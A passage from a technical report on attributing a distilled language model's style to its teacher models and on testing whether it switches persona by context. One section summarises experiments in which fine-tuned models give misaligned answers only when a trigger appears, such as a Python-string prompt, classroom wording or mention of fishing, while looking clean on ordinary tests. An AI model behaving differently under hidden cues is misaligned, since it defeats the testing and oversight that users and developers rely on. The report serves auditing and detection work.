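where ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token, R is the earlier checkpoint and S is the student. The score is therefore how much better the student predicts the teacher's answer than the earlier checkpoint does. The teacher with the highest average score is the most likely source.

An invented example shows why the correction matters.

| Answers from | ℓ under earlier checkpoint | ℓ under student | Score |
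|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Teacher B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Distillation improved the student's predictions of teacher A's answers three times as much as its predictions of teacher B's. B's answers still have the higher raw likelihood under the student, but they were easier to predict before distillation.

Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students, using four small base models, three teachers and two sets of mathematics and reasoning prompts, and kept the 19 whose benchmark results improved. They added a fourth candidate that had taught none of the students and tested on prompts outside each student's training set. The score identified the right teacher for all 19 students. Raw likelihood without the earlier checkpoint identified it for two, fewer than the five or so expected from guessing. The method also worked with programming prompts, and in one series of runs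 it identified the right teacher after the student had seen only 32 training examples.

Rawat and colleagues' method for identifying a model's teacher depends heavily on reasoning traces, the working that some models write before their final answer. From ten candidates, they correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of seven public models, but they identified it for none of the seven when they scored only R1's final answers. This seriously limits the method's use for studying persona, since much of a model's manner towards users appears in the final answer.

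Rawat and colleagues assume that at most one of the candidates taught the student, and they score the teachers' answers, not the student's own. With several teachers, the score would mainly show which teachers the student can imitate, and would barely depend on how often it imitates each one. This follows from the mixture formula given earlier. If teacher A wrote a share *w* of the pooled answers to a prompt, a perfectly fitted student gives any answer by A at least *w* times the probability that A gives it, so the student's total loss on that answer exceeds A's by at most log(1/*w*).

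A student that writes like A in 10% of its answers and one that always does would differ in their scores for A by at most 2.3 nats over a whole answer, or 0.006 nats per token if the answer has 400 tokens. This difference is small compared with 0.067, the lead over the runner-up that best separated true teachers from false ones in Rawat and colleagues' controlled tests. Scoring only the first 20 tokens would help, because the first student's extra loss falls mostly on the first few tokens and the same 2.3 nats would come to 0.115 per token. Real students fit their teachers less perfectly, so the size of the effect needs testing.

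### Profiles of the student's own answers

To measure how often a student behaves like teacher A, a tester has to score the student's answers. Rawat and colleagues scored answers by their probability under each teacher, but this method identified the right teacher for at most 9 of the 19 students on new prompts from a similar field.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, had more success with SCOUT, a method that needs only the text of the answers. Like Wadhwa and colleagues, they count part-of-speech patterns, in this case sequences of three to five parts of speech. SCOUT averages the counts over each candidate teacher's answers to form a profile. On mathematics, the most distinctive patterns of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B include those in clipped sentences such as "Need third", while those of Qwen3-8B come from variants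 of "let me". SCOUT then drops the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least between candidates and measures the distance from each student answer to each profile.

These distances are not directly comparable, because some candidates write in a generic way that is close to everyone's. SCOUT therefore calibrates each distance against the other candidates:

*z* = (*d* − μ) / σ.

Here *d* is the distance from the student's answer to a candidate's profile, and μ is the average distance to that profile from the other candidates' answers to the same prompt. σ is the spread of those other candidates' distances over all prompts. A low *z* means the student is closer to the candidate than an unrelated model would be.

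Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models descended from two students of R1. Most of the twelve had undergone further reinforcement learning. Using 200 prompts from each of four sets, SCOUT assigned all twelve to R1 every time. Jang and colleagues also recorded how often each method ranked R1 first among the ten candidates on a single prompt.

| Method | Mathematics prompts | Conversation prompts |
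|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 71–80% | 75–85% |
| Rawat and colleagues' score | 94–96% | 36–44% |

The likelihood score is clearly better on mathematics and much worse on conversation. A tester who relied on it might conclude that these models behave like R1 when solving problems and like another model when chatting, although the difference could come from a weakness in the measure. SCOUT's results on conversation are also less reliable than they look. On one of the two conversation sets, it assigned all twelve models to R1 when it dropped 10% or 15% of the patterns, but only one of them when it dropped none or 25%. The twelve models also come from only two students, so they are not twelve independent successes.

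Jang and colleagues also studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model trained on instruction data that included answers by both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. After this training, its answers had moved closer to those of both teachers, relative to the other candidates, and they remained closer to both in four later versions of the model. These results are averages over many answers, so they are consistent with the model either blending the two teachers or switching between them.

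In the other experiment, Jang and colleagues trained students on one teacher's answers and then on another's. Once the students had trained on only 200 answers from the second teacher, SCOUT assigned all 36 of them to it. For a separate set of 18 students that had completed the second round, the researchers removed the second teacher from the candidates, and SCOUT picked out the first teacher for only six, no better than chance. When a developer uses teachers one after another, the last may therefore dominate, at least in syntax. Failing to find the first teacher's patterns wouldn't prove that the student never learned from it.

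### Tracing one sentence at a time

A single answer may begin like one teacher and end like another. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed a method in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* that can be adapted to detect this. They have a distilled student answer new questions, then feed its answers to three models: the teacher, the student before distillation and the distilled student. For each model, they calculate a sentence's probability as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long sentences don't score lower merely because of their length.

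Comparing the three probabilities puts each sentence into one of four categories, in this order:

- **Shared sentence:** all three probabilities are nearly equal, so distillation changed little.
- **Teacher sentence:** the teacher's probability is well above the original student's.
- **Student sentence:** the original student's probability is well above the teacher's.
- **Boosted sentence:** the teacher and the original student roughly agree, but the distilled student's probability differs from theirs and is usually higher.

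Separate thresholds define "nearly equal" and "well above". In the three distilled models that Liu and colleagues studied, Teacher and Boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer, where the models analyse the question and plan their steps.

One of the three was LIMO-v2, a reasoning model trained on only 800 examples from several teachers. Liu and colleagues analysed all of its answers with one candidate teacher, then repeated the analysis with others. Whichever teacher they used, Boosted sentences were more common in the later parts of correct solutions than in the later parts of incorrect ones. This describes how the student works, but it doesn't assign each sentence to one teacher, because a sentence that two teachers would both have written counts as a Teacher sentence in both analyses.

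A tester could solve this by comparing the teachers directly. The rule proposed here assigns a sentence to A only if A's probability exceeds both the original student's and B's by the threshold. The table applies the rule to invented probabilities with a threshold of 0.1. Liu and colleagues got their best results with this value when they used a similar comparison to select training data.

| Original student | Teacher A | Teacher B | Assignment |
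|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.22 | A |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Either teacher |
| 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.47 | No evidence for either |

Later sentences in an answer need more caution because each model's probabilities depend on everything the student has already written. Once an answer has begun in A's manner, B may also give a high probability to text that continues in that manner. The method also requires token probabilities from every teacher, which companies with closed models may not provide.

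### Plotting resemblance by context

To look for switching, a tester can turn these measures into one score per answer. With SCOUT, for example, the score could be *z* for B minus *z* for A. A low *z* means close resemblance, so a positive score indicates that the answer is closer to A, and a negative score that it is closer to B. The tester samples many answers to each prompt and plots their scores separately for mathematics, advice and any other context of interest.

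The plot should show the same patterns as the earlier warmth ratings. Random switching would give two groups of scores in every context, while context-triggered switching might put the mathematics scores near A and the advice scores near B. If the groups overlap too much to tell apart by eye, the same variance and mixture calculations apply.

A second plot can show each sentence's score in order. For the grieving user who asks how to split the cost of a funeral, it could show whether the answer moves towards teacher A when the arithmetic begins and back towards teacher B afterwards.

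Both plots extend the published methods. Rawat and colleagues assume a single teacher, and the accuracy figures for single prompts come from models with one documented teacher. SCOUT also needs more candidates than A and B, because with only those two, the calibration for A would depend entirely on B's answers. The tester should therefore include several unrelated models in the pool.

The plots show resemblance only in what the score measures. Part-of-speech patterns capture sentence structure, so comparing values requires a separate score.

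### False signs of switching

The most basic mistake is to confuse topic with style. Suppose teacher A supervised the mathematics and teacher B the advice. A classifier trained on those answers to tell the teachers apart can be perfectly accurate just by recognising mathematics. It would then attribute any model's mathematics to A and its advice to B, even if the model never learned from either.

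To prevent this, both teachers should answer every test prompt, including those outside the field they supervised, and the tester should compare their answers to the same prompt. Some risk remains because style and subject matter overlap. Several of the patterns that distinguish Gemma in mathematics involve the markup around formulas, which would not appear in advice about a bereavement. When Jang and colleagues removed the markup, none of Gemma's ten most distinctive patterns survived in the same form, but nine of Qwen3-8B's did.

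A teacher's style can also change with its instructions. Rawat and colleagues trained four students on answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote under a highly customised prompt. When they tested with Llama's default style, they identified Llama as the teacher of only two. Showing the candidate teachers a few of the student's answers beforehand raised this to three. The tester should therefore prompt the teachers with the instructions they had when they wrote the training data, if these are available.

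Teachers that learned from each other are harder to tell apart. If teacher B trained on teacher A's answers, B shares some of A's habits, and a student could have picked them up from either. Rawat and colleagues ran into this problem with public models. Their scores suggested that QwQ-32B had learned from R1, and that R1 might in turn have learned from OpenAI's o1 or an earlier QwQ model, though they treat these results as preliminary. Jang and colleagues likewise found that adding close relatives of the true teacher to the candidates sharply reduced exact attribution. This matters especially for multi-teacher distillation, because developers often derive all the teachers from one base model, whereas the controlled tests mostly used teachers from different families.

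The student may also resemble a teacher before any distillation, for example if both are built on Qwen models. SCOUT's calibration can't remove this resemblance, because it makes the same correction for every student. Scoring the student's resemblance to the teacher before distillation and subtracting that from the score afterward would remove it.

A classifier that must choose between teachers A and B will assign every answer to one of them, even if the student learned its manner from a third model. An apparent switch from A to B might then only mean that the third model resembles A in some contexts and B in others. Letting the method reject every candidate helps. When Jang and colleagues removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT did not wrongly accept another teacher for any of the 19 students in either the mathematics or the conversation experiment. Rawat and colleagues' test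 made this error for 5 of 19 students when its threshold had been set without any students of the true teacher.

Both methods name a teacher only when the leading candidate is clearly ahead of the runner-up. A student that resembles two of its teachers equally therefore gets the same result as one that resembles no candidate. To distinguish these cases, the tester should report the score for every teacher and include unrelated models in the comparison. The scores would then show that the first student resembles both teachers more than it resembles the unrelated models.

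### Calibrating on students with one teacher

The same ambiguity affects single answers. If a classifier gives an answer a 50% probability of being from teacher A, the answer may combine habits of both teachers or contain no habit of either, or the classifier may work poorly on this kind of prompt.

Students trained on one teacher alone can help separate these cases. The tester trains one student on A's answers to all the prompts and another on B's, then scores these two and the two-teacher student in each context. All three start from the same base model. The single-teacher students are a better standard than the teachers' own texts because a small student copies its teacher imperfectly. The table shows invented averages for the classifier's probability of A.

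| Context | A-only student | B-only student | Before distillation | Two-teacher student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Advice | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tenancy law | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two-teacher student scores 0.50 in every row, but only the mathematics result shows that it has moved towards A. In advice, the student may have kept its earlier habits. On tenancy law, the classifier barely distinguishes a student of A from a student of B, so the score there is almost uninformative.

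If the classifier works reasonably well, the tester can also correct for its errors. Suppose it labels 80% of the A-only student's answers as A's, along with 30% of the B-only student's. If the two-teacher student switches between teachers, following A in a share *s* of its answers and B in the rest, the classifier should label 0.8*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) of them as A's. An observed rate of 55% gives an estimate of *s* = 50%. With 200 independent answers, the standard error of that estimate is about 7 percentage points, even if both error rates are known exactly.

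This calculation assumes that the student switches between teachers, but a student that blends them could also produce a rate of 55%. To tell switching from blending, the tester has to compare the full distributions of scores. If the student switches, its distribution should match some mixture of the A-only and B-only students' distributions. If it blends, many of its answers should have intermediate scores that are rare for both of those students. The tester can't tell which is happening when the A-only and B-only distributions largely overlap.

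Rawat and colleagues' results show why each teacher needs its own calibration. Their threshold for deciding whether any candidate had taught a student gave the right answer in 83% of cases when the student was built on a new base model, but in only 61% when the teacher was new. Their full test detected all twelve students of the two reasoning models but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, whose signal was much fainter. If A were a reasoning model and B were Llama, uncalibrated scores could make A look like the main teacher of a student that had learned equally from both.

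## Changing the prompt and context to look for switches

Once a tester can score how closely an answer resembles each teacher, they can check whether changes to the prompt affect that score. In a consistency probe, the tester asks the same question repeatedly, changing one feature of the surrounding text at a time. If the student answers like warm teacher B when the question is in plain English but like curt teacher A when it is placed in a code template, the template has probably triggered a switch.

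### Holding the question fixed

The tester starts with questions that both teachers can answer but answer in clearly different ways. For each question, the tester samples perhaps 20 answers to a plain version at temperature 1, then changes one feature of the prompt or context and samples another 20. The tester scores both sets for resemblance to each teacher. A shift suggests switching only if it brings the answers closer to one of the teachers and is larger than the usual variation among answers to the plain version.

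The features worth changing are the wording, language, subject, format, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), preceding conversation and length. Some of these need care, because changing them can also change the question. To vary the subject, the tester can keep a dilemma, such as whether to report a colleague's mistake, and move it from a software team to a hospital ward. To vary the length, the tester can add background that is irrelevant to the answer.

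Rewording alone changes answers a little. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes a test of 42 models on 30 questions, each in five versions, with 20 answers sampled for each version. The average similarity in meaning was 0.821 between answers to an identical prompt and 0.781 between answers to different wordings of it. Most of the variation between wordings would therefore have appeared without any rewording, but a tester who skipped the repeated sampling might attribute all of it to the wording. The similarity score mainly measures what an answer is about, so it could miss a change of manner.

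Translation changes the wording as well as the language, so a tester needs at least two wordings in each language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used this control with a 62-item questionnaire on political views. Scores on the official and reworded items correlated at 0.920 in English, 0.927 in Spanish and 0.944 in French, and between 0.79 and 0.97 for individual models. The overall pattern of differences between languages remained after rewording, but the estimates for individual models sometimes changed substantially. A student that seems to follow teacher A in French and teacher B in English may therefore just be reacting to the wording of one translation.

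Stable answers across paraphrases are weak evidence against switching, because a paraphrase usually leaves the trigger in place. Murray and colleagues took prompts that had made models behave inappropriately, for example by writing unrequested code, and made 20 variations of each with the same substance. Across 100 samples of each variation, the failure rates fell only slightly and mostly stayed in the tens of percent. The models kept failing because they reacted to a feature that all the wordings shared.

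### Which changes should make a difference

Some changes to the prompt or context give a student a good reason to answer differently. For each feature, the table lists how one adaptable character might change its behavior, and a change that would suggest a switch if it matched a particular teacher.

| Feature changed | Reasonable adaptation | Possible sign of a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Slightly different emphasis | Different priorities |
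| Language | Local forms of politeness | A different claimed name or maker |
| Subject | More technical detail | Different usual example names |
| Format | Shorter answer, matching layout | Different advice |
| System prompt | Whatever the prompt requests | Unrelated habits that it doesn't mention |
| Preceding conversation | References to what the user said | A lasting change after an irrelevant exchange |
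| Length | Picking out the main question | Different willingness to accept risk |

Whether a change in the model's behavior is a persona switch or ordinary adaptation depends on the exact cue. A user who writes in a hurry may want a short answer, so a shorter reply can be adaptation. Testers should decide which changes count as adaptation before they see the results, since almost any change can look reasonable afterwards.

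A system prompt that asks for bluntness will make nearly any model sound more like A, so it reveals little about the student. A more useful prompt contains information unrelated to manner, such as the date or the name of a fictional company. The tester should also run the prompts that users will encounter, because Murray and colleagues found that a system prompt can suppress a behaviour that appears without one.

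### Crossing topics with formats

Suppose teacher A supervised all the student's programming prompts and teacher B all its requests for advice. Most of the programming prompts contained code, and almost none of the advice prompts did. If the student is curt about a programming problem, the tester can't tell whether it reacted to the topic or the format, because the two occurred together in training. A crossed design separates them by presenting every question in every format, including combinations that the training data lacked.

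One advice question might be "My sister owes me £1,240 and has just lost her job. What should I write to her?" The plain version gives the student only these sentences, while the other puts them in a comment in a Python file, above an empty variable called "answer". The programming questions also have two versions, one describing the problem in ordinary prose and the other showing the code.

The template gives the student a reason to write less, and perhaps to drop the friendly question that B usually puts at the end, but not to change an arbitrary habit such as which name it uses for people in examples. Suppose A uses Alex and B uses Sam, both in draft letters and in sample data for programs. The tester can then count how often the student uses Alex. The percentages below are invented.

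| The student responds to | Advice, prose | Advice, code format | Programming, prose | Programming, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Format only | 5% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Topic and format | 5% | 51% | 80% | 99% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first three rows show nearly the same results for the two ordinary combinations, advice in prose and programming in code, so only the unusual combinations distinguish those rows. The last row fits a student that picks a name at random, whatever the prompt.

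In the third row, the code format multiplies the odds of A's name by 20 for both topics, from 1:19 to about 1:1 for advice and from 4:1 to 80:1 for programming. By Bayes' rule, a student would show this pattern if it treated topic and format as independent evidence about which teacher is speaking. Testers should compare odds as well as percentages, because a percentage already near 100 has little room to rise. Here the format adds 46 percentage points for advice but only 19 for programming, even though it changes the odds by the same factor.

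The tester then swaps cues to check which part of the format matters. They replace the Python file with something equally odd that neither teacher's prompts contained, such as a parcel label with a blank field. If the parcel label also brings out A's name, the student may be reacting to any unfamiliar layout. The tester should also try the reverse, adding to a programming question the sort of personal preamble that usually comes with a request for advice. If such preambles are a cue for B, B's name should become more common.

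Testers should give the same prompts to the student as it was before distillation, and to a control student whose teachers the developer assigned at random. A shift towards A's name in the control student would need another explanation. In a similar comparison, Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of the data-extraction tasks used to train Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The comparison model, Qwen2-7B, barely changed.

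### Models that misbehave only on cue

Dubiński and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that a fine-tuned model can look uniform on standard tests while its behavior still depends on cues. They tested for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misaligned more broadly. They asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each at temperature 1. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and they counted coherent answers that scored below 30 as misaligned.

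In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained a poisonous ingredient or an unsafe step, and every other recipe was safe. The harmful recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. The researchers then asked each of the eight questions in its ordinary form and in a version that mentioned fishing or the sea. With 20% harmful recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these two questions.

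The second experiment mixed two very different kinds of data, insecure code and helpful answers to ordinary chat requests. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to write its answer inside a Python string. In a third experiment, the insecure code came first and the helpful chat followed, as it might if a developer tried to repair a bad model.

A fourth experiment used prompts that explicitly asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. With this framing, standard tests no longer show the broad effect. Dubiński and colleagues reworded the test questions in similar classroom language and added a note that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. The table shows the average rates of misaligned answers across the eight questions.

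| Training data | Model | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | Python string | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | Python string | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4.1 | Python string | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chats | GPT-4o | Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
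| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Classroom wording | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4o | Classroom wording | Near zero | 0.3% |

The controls make it unlikely that the cues alone caused this. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with the Python prompt, and GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost none with or without the classroom wording. The researchers also discarded answers that were mostly code, or mostly recipes in the fish experiment, so that a model wouldn't count as misaligned just for continuing its training task.

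The cue didn't have to match the training data exactly. A web-application template, a blank Python variable and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer all raised the rate, though the note raised it less. When Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on bad security advice instead of insecure code, a request to explain things to a complete beginner worked as a cue.

Some models separated the contexts less cleanly. GPT-4.1 already misbehaved on several ordinary questions when only 10% of its recipes were poisonous, and it did so more as that share grew. Results on individual questions also differed from the average. On a question that offered the model one wish, GPT-4o's rate of misbehavior under the Python prompt rose and then fell as the share of insecure code increased. The researchers trained six models at each of three key mixtures to check that this wasn't chance.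 A tester should report results for each question, because a strong switch on two questions can disappear in an average over eight.

### From bad behaviour to whole characters

Training on the fish recipes resembles assigning teachers by subject, because every fish recipe in the training data was unsafe and the subject perfectly predicted the behaviour. The student then applied what it had learned to questions that weren't about cooking. A student taught programming by A and advice by B might similarly carry A's manner into any conversation that mentions software, including one about a divorce. Testing with only plain prompts is inadequate, since GPT-4o looked equally good on them whether insecure code made up 20% or 90% of its training data.

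In the mixture of code and chat, a Claude model wrote the insecure code and GPT-4.1 wrote the chat answers. But Dubiński and colleagues scored only harmfulness, so the study can't show whether the Python prompt also made the students sound more like Claude.

The size of the effect may not carry over, since answers from two well-behaved teachers differ less than harmful and harmless answers do. But a difference in tone shows up in almost every training answer, so it could be easier to learn than harmful behavior that appears only rarely. The experiments don't show which of these matters more.

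Experiments with inoculation prompting are also relevant to the choice between pooled answers and training on the student's own text. In this method, developers add an instruction to the training prompts to explain the bad behaviour, hoping the model won't repeat it elsewhere. Here the instruction was to answer trivia questions wrongly. After training, the same instruction brought out misaligned answers to other kinds of questions. The rate was 21.6% for a GPT-4.1 model trained on wrong answers from Qwen3-32B, and 11.6% for one trained on GPT-4.1's own wrong answers. In a similar test, training models on their own answers reduced the rate from 18.4% to 2.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1, but only from 16.1% to 15.1% for Qwen3-32B.

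Dubiński and colleagues then collected wrong answers from five models and sorted them by how unlikely the student found them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the training instruction rose from 0.2% with the most likely answers to 8.7% with the second least likely, then fell to 7.4% with the least likely. This suggests that unfamiliar text from a distant teacher makes the student depend more on cues. However, all five models had followed the same instruction to give wrong answers, so the student had no contrasting characters to choose from. Training a student on its own saved answers also differs from on-policy distillation, because no teacher scores them.

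### Drift over a long conversation

A student can also change over a conversation without any particular cue. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models kept up a character assigned by the system prompt. The eight fictional characters included the computer HAL 9000 and the manager Michael Scott, and a ninth condition had no character. In each condition, every model had conversations of just over 100 rounds. Some were interviews about the character's life and opinions, and others consisted of ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans.

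To measure the change, the researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to all of it, and added the same test questions after each cut. This method is also useful for a distilled student because it varies only what comes before the question. The researchers also had a judge model rate how well every reply in the conversations matched the character's knowledge and style and stayed in role. On a sample of 50 replies, 94% of the judge's ratings were within one point of a human's on the five-point scale.

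The models drifted out of character in both kinds of conversation, but much sooner when users made ordinary requests. In those conversations, the ratings were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered, while in the interviews they fell significantly only in the final rounds. Larger models stayed in character better, though a gap remained even in the largest. All the conversations fitted well within the models' input limits, so lost text can't explain the decline.

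As the characters faded, the models answered more like they did without them. Luz de Araujo and colleagues looked for combinations of words that distinguished a model's answers in character from its answers without one. By the end of the conversations, the number of these combinations had fallen by 41%. Personality scores from questions asked after the conversations also moved towards those of the model with no character. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that models prompted to be sarcastic or cold similarly returned to their default styles.

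In a review of earlier work, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes the hypothesis that a prompted character drifts because the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. This can't directly explain drift in a distilled student, whose default manner comes from its weights. But a default can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* found such drift in internal activations during conversations about therapy and philosophy with no system prompt.

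Timing helps distinguish drift from a switch. Suppose a student sounds like teacher B at the start of a conversation and like teacher A later. The tester can introduce a suspected cue, such as a block of code, at round 5 in some conversations, at round 15 in others and never in the rest. If the change follows the cue, the student has probably switched. If it happens around round 20 regardless, drift is more likely. Removing the cue gives weaker evidence, since answers already written in A's manner can keep the student sounding like A. The tester can avoid this by asking the original question in a new conversation.

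Averages can make abrupt changes look gradual. If every conversation with the student has a 5% chance per round of switching permanently from B to A, about 60% will still follow B after 10 rounds and 36% after 20. The average declines smoothly, although each conversation that switches does so in a single jump. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report curves averaged over characters and models, so the curves don't show whether a typical conversation changed slowly or suddenly. Testers should plot individual conversations before calling a change gradual.

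*SPASM* (2026) tests models that simulate people by repeating fixed questions about the character's concerns, emotions and motives during a conversation. It turns each answer into a numerical representation of its meaning and measures the distance from the answer given before the conversation. For a distilled student, the tester also needs to measure the distance from each teacher's answers and from the student's own answers before distillation.

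Questions with a fixed factual answer make a useful control. In the long programming sessions of *ContextEcho* (2026), factual answers stayed nearly constant for almost all models while answers about identity and tone drifted. The drift began almost immediately in some models and after tens of steps in others. Replacing the session history with a summary did not reliably reset the drift.

The models in these tests were mostly continuing sessions recorded from other systems. This would be a confound for a student of several teachers, because a history full of teacher A's replies could itself push the student towards A. The conversation before the test question should therefore contain the student's own replies, or replies by a model unrelated to the teachers. To test whether a teacher's style acts as a cue, a tester can compare histories of equal length by A and B, and also run both through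 the student before distillation.

### Cues that nobody tried

A student that passes all these probes has been consistent only across the cues in them. Seven features with five settings each give 78,125 combinations, and the actual trigger may not be among the settings. Dubiński and colleagues think someone who doesn't know the training data is unlikely to guess the cues. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler when a prompt used a certain format, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to contain the effect. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, even in that format. But telling them never to adopt unexpected characters brought the claim back in a substantial share of answers. With an instruction to be funny when roleplaying, the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models that differed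 only in their random seed.

A tester can easily miss a rare switch even with the right cue. At the 0.41% rate that remained after the 10,000 helpful chats, about two-thirds of 100-answer samples would contain no misaligned answer. If a tester finds no switch in 300 independent answers, the true rate for that cue could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

The training records should show which teacher supervised each prompt, so an auditor with access to them can narrow the search to features that were much more common in one teacher's prompts than in the other's. Murray and colleagues found a strong example in Tülu 3's data, where 23% of the prompts in one mathematics dataset contained LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. If teacher A had supervised the first dataset and teacher B the others, LaTeX in a prompt would multiply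 the odds that A had supervised it by about 330. The first dataset's answers often used a Python tool for algebra, and adding LaTeX to new problems made Tülu 3 use that tool 50% more often.

Some cues in the records would surprise a human auditor. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, 85% of them in a single programming dataset, and the model sometimes wrote code in response to formal vocabulary. Murray and colleagues found this connection using TURF, a tool that starts from an inappropriate answer, retrieves training answers with the same fault and counts which features their prompts share. In one case, they also tested the cause directly by retraining with different amounts of data. Tülu 3 wrongly rejected true facts because of about 250 examples that rejected false claims about inventors, and either removing those examples or adding true claims reduced the error.

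Outside auditors rarely have such records. They can use a search like SURF, also by Murray and colleagues, which needs only the model's answers. It writes prompts from random combinations of up to five features, scores the answers for a specified fault, then favours the features that produced the highest scores. SURF found faults in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, although its list of features came from Tülu 3's training prompts. To apply it to a distilled student, an auditor would replace the fault with a description of A's habits and search among requests for advice. The auditor would need to know those habits in advance. The published search also covers only single exchanges, so it would miss a switch that appears only after several turns.

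## Asking the model who it is

A tester who doesn't know which habits to search for can start by checking whether the model gives the wrong name, since that is the easiest habit to recognise. If a student built on a Qwen model introduces itself as Claude whenever a prompt contains code, the tester can notice this without analysing its writing style. The tester needs only one question to get an identity claim, and no access to the teachers. But a model's name is only loosely connected to the rest of its persona, and several things other than a teacher can change it.

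### Direct and indirect questions

A direct question asks for the model's name, maker or model family. An indirect one asks for something that depends on them, such as where its maker has its headquarters or where programmers can find its documentation. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) put such questions to 27 models and distinguished six kinds of mistake: a wrong name, a link to another company's service, a claim to abilities the model lacks, a wrong description of itself, a false relationship with a company, and a wrong maker. Wrong makers accounted for 63% of the mistakes, and there were almost no wrong names. Li and colleagues suspect that companies had already corrected wrong names, the error that had attracted the most attention. A tester who asks only for a name could therefore miss most of these mistakes.

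Indirect answers are harder to interpret. A headquarters in San Francisco fits both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a model may get a fact about its maker wrong. Its stated knowledge cutoff is not independent evidence either. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a LessWrong post about seven models, the cutoff a model gave changed to match the name the system prompt assigned.

The wording of a question can also suggest the answer. Li and colleagues describe a user who asked Google's Bard, in Chinese, whether Baidu had developed it. Bard said yes, denied that Google had developed it, and gave the same answer when the user repeated the question in English. Some later models reject such suggestions. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models corrected the researchers and named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, though none gave its exact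 model name. A tester should therefore ask open questions first, each in a new conversation, and score the model family before the version.

System prompts can also change the name a model gives. In the LessWrong post on seven models, models were given other models' names, and in 29 of 38 pairings the model accepted the name at least 90% of the time. A model that calls itself Claude after a prompt tells it that it is Claude is only following an instruction. Some companies that host models also insert hidden system prompts. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, left out 25 others for this reason.

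### Scoring answers, including those that name two makers

Sorting answers only into right and wrong discards useful information. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) sort them into four categories: the correct identity, a wrong identity stated in the first person, a wrong identity offered as a guess or in a role, and no identity at all. They embed the question in another task and follow up to three times, more directly each time. Their strict rate counts only wrong identities stated in the first person, while the lenient rate adds the guesses. For MiniMax-M2.5, the strict rate was 82% and the lenient rate was 96%.

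Both rates use all conversations as the denominator, including those in which the model gave no identity. A model that always declines to name itself therefore scores 0%, the same as one that always names itself correctly. For a student of two teachers, the "wrong" category also needs to be split into teacher A's name, teacher B's name and a third model's name, because only the first two are relevant to switching.

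A keyword search assigns these categories poorly, since an answer such as "I'm not ChatGPT" contains the word ChatGPT. Judge models do better, but their accuracy depends on how narrowly the tester defines a mistake. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked samples of their judge's decisions by hand for four models. When any contradiction about identity counted as a mistake, 78–90% of the answers the judge flagged were real mistakes. That share rose to 96–100% when only a false claim to be another known model or company counted.

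Some answers contain more than one identity. In an experiment on imitation described below, the judge assigned each such answer to the identity the model finally settled on, so "I was created by OpenAI and I am Claude" counted as Claude. This rule hardly affected the totals, because only 2.2% of the answers contained several identities. With two teachers, however, these answers could be the most interesting, because a student that gives A's name and B's maker in one sentence has combined the two teachers, and a rule that forces a choice would record it as following only one. The tester should score name and maker separately and keep a category for answers that mix identities. A mixed answer isn't always a mistake, though. Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on GPT's outputs, and some of Phi-4's answers named a collaboration between OpenAI and Microsoft.

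### Learning a name that the training data never mentions

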